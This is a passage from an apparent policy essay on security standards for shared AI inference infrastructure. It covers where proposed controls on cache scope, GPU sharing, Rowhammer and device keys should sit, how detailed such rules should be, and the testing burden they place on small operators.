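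The proposals also belong in different documents. The controls on cache scope and model admission would fit NIST's planned overlay on generative AI. Attestation and the five controls on GPU sharing, memory, networks and DPUs would suit a new infrastructure overlay. Controls on device keys and offline updates could extend EN 303 645 and IEC 62443.

NIST's January outline invites suggestions for new controls as well as changes to existing ones. Its layout links each control to an attack in NIST's taxonomy. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next taxonomy on 9 November, with a focus on AI agents. Comments close on 18 December, so researchers have time to ask for entries on cache timing and Rowhammer.

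### How detailed should the rules be?

Detailed rules are most useful against known mistakes. An assessor with the right checklist could quickly find the outdated container software and misconfigured network partitions that turned up in the SemiAnalysis tests. With only a general instruction to separate tenants, the assessor wouldn't know where to look.

The main objection to writing detailed controls into standards is that the details go out of date. A rule based on NVIDIA's July 2025 advice about Rowhammer might have allowed hostile tenants to share any card with ECC enabled. GPUThor made that advice out of date within thirteen months. NIST's overlay project has taken longer than that without producing a full draft, so such a rule could have been obsolete before anyone had to follow it.

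In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. This is a good reason not to treat any list of tests as complete, but it doesn't justify leaving out checks that are easy to run and catch mistakes operators keep making.

The best compromise is to keep the required result in the control and put the technical settings in a dated annex. The control could state that one tenant must not be able to change another's memory. The annex would list the affected cards and the current advice on ECC, and each entry would expire after a year unless somebody reviewed it. NIST plans to publish the finished overlays online in several data formats, which should make frequent changes easier.

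Detailed rules can also burden small operators. Suppose each test takes two days to set up, and a start-up runs one chatbot on a rented server. All ten tests would take 20 days, but the start-up controls only the cache and the model files, so it needs four. The cloud company should run the five tests on GPU sharing, memory, networks and DPUs. If it shares one report with 400 such customers, the work takes 10 days instead of 4,000.

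Operators can also reuse test results across standards. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, maps 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. A start-up could use such a map to submit the results of one cache test to several assessors.

A list of tests may encourage operators to do only what is on it. A service could pass the cache-scope test and still leak answers through a semantic cache, which salts don't protect. Assessors therefore need the power to fail a service under the general control even if it passes every listed test, and enough technical knowledge to use that power. The supercomputer draft advises organisations to choose assessors who know these systems.

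Standards bodies should start with controls on cache scope, memory clearing and fabric keys, because failures there can expose customers' data without any visible fault. The tests for these controls need few resources, and the required results should stay the same when the hardware changes. Rules on which GPUs tenants may share will need revising more often, because each GPU generation fixes some leaks and may introduce others.
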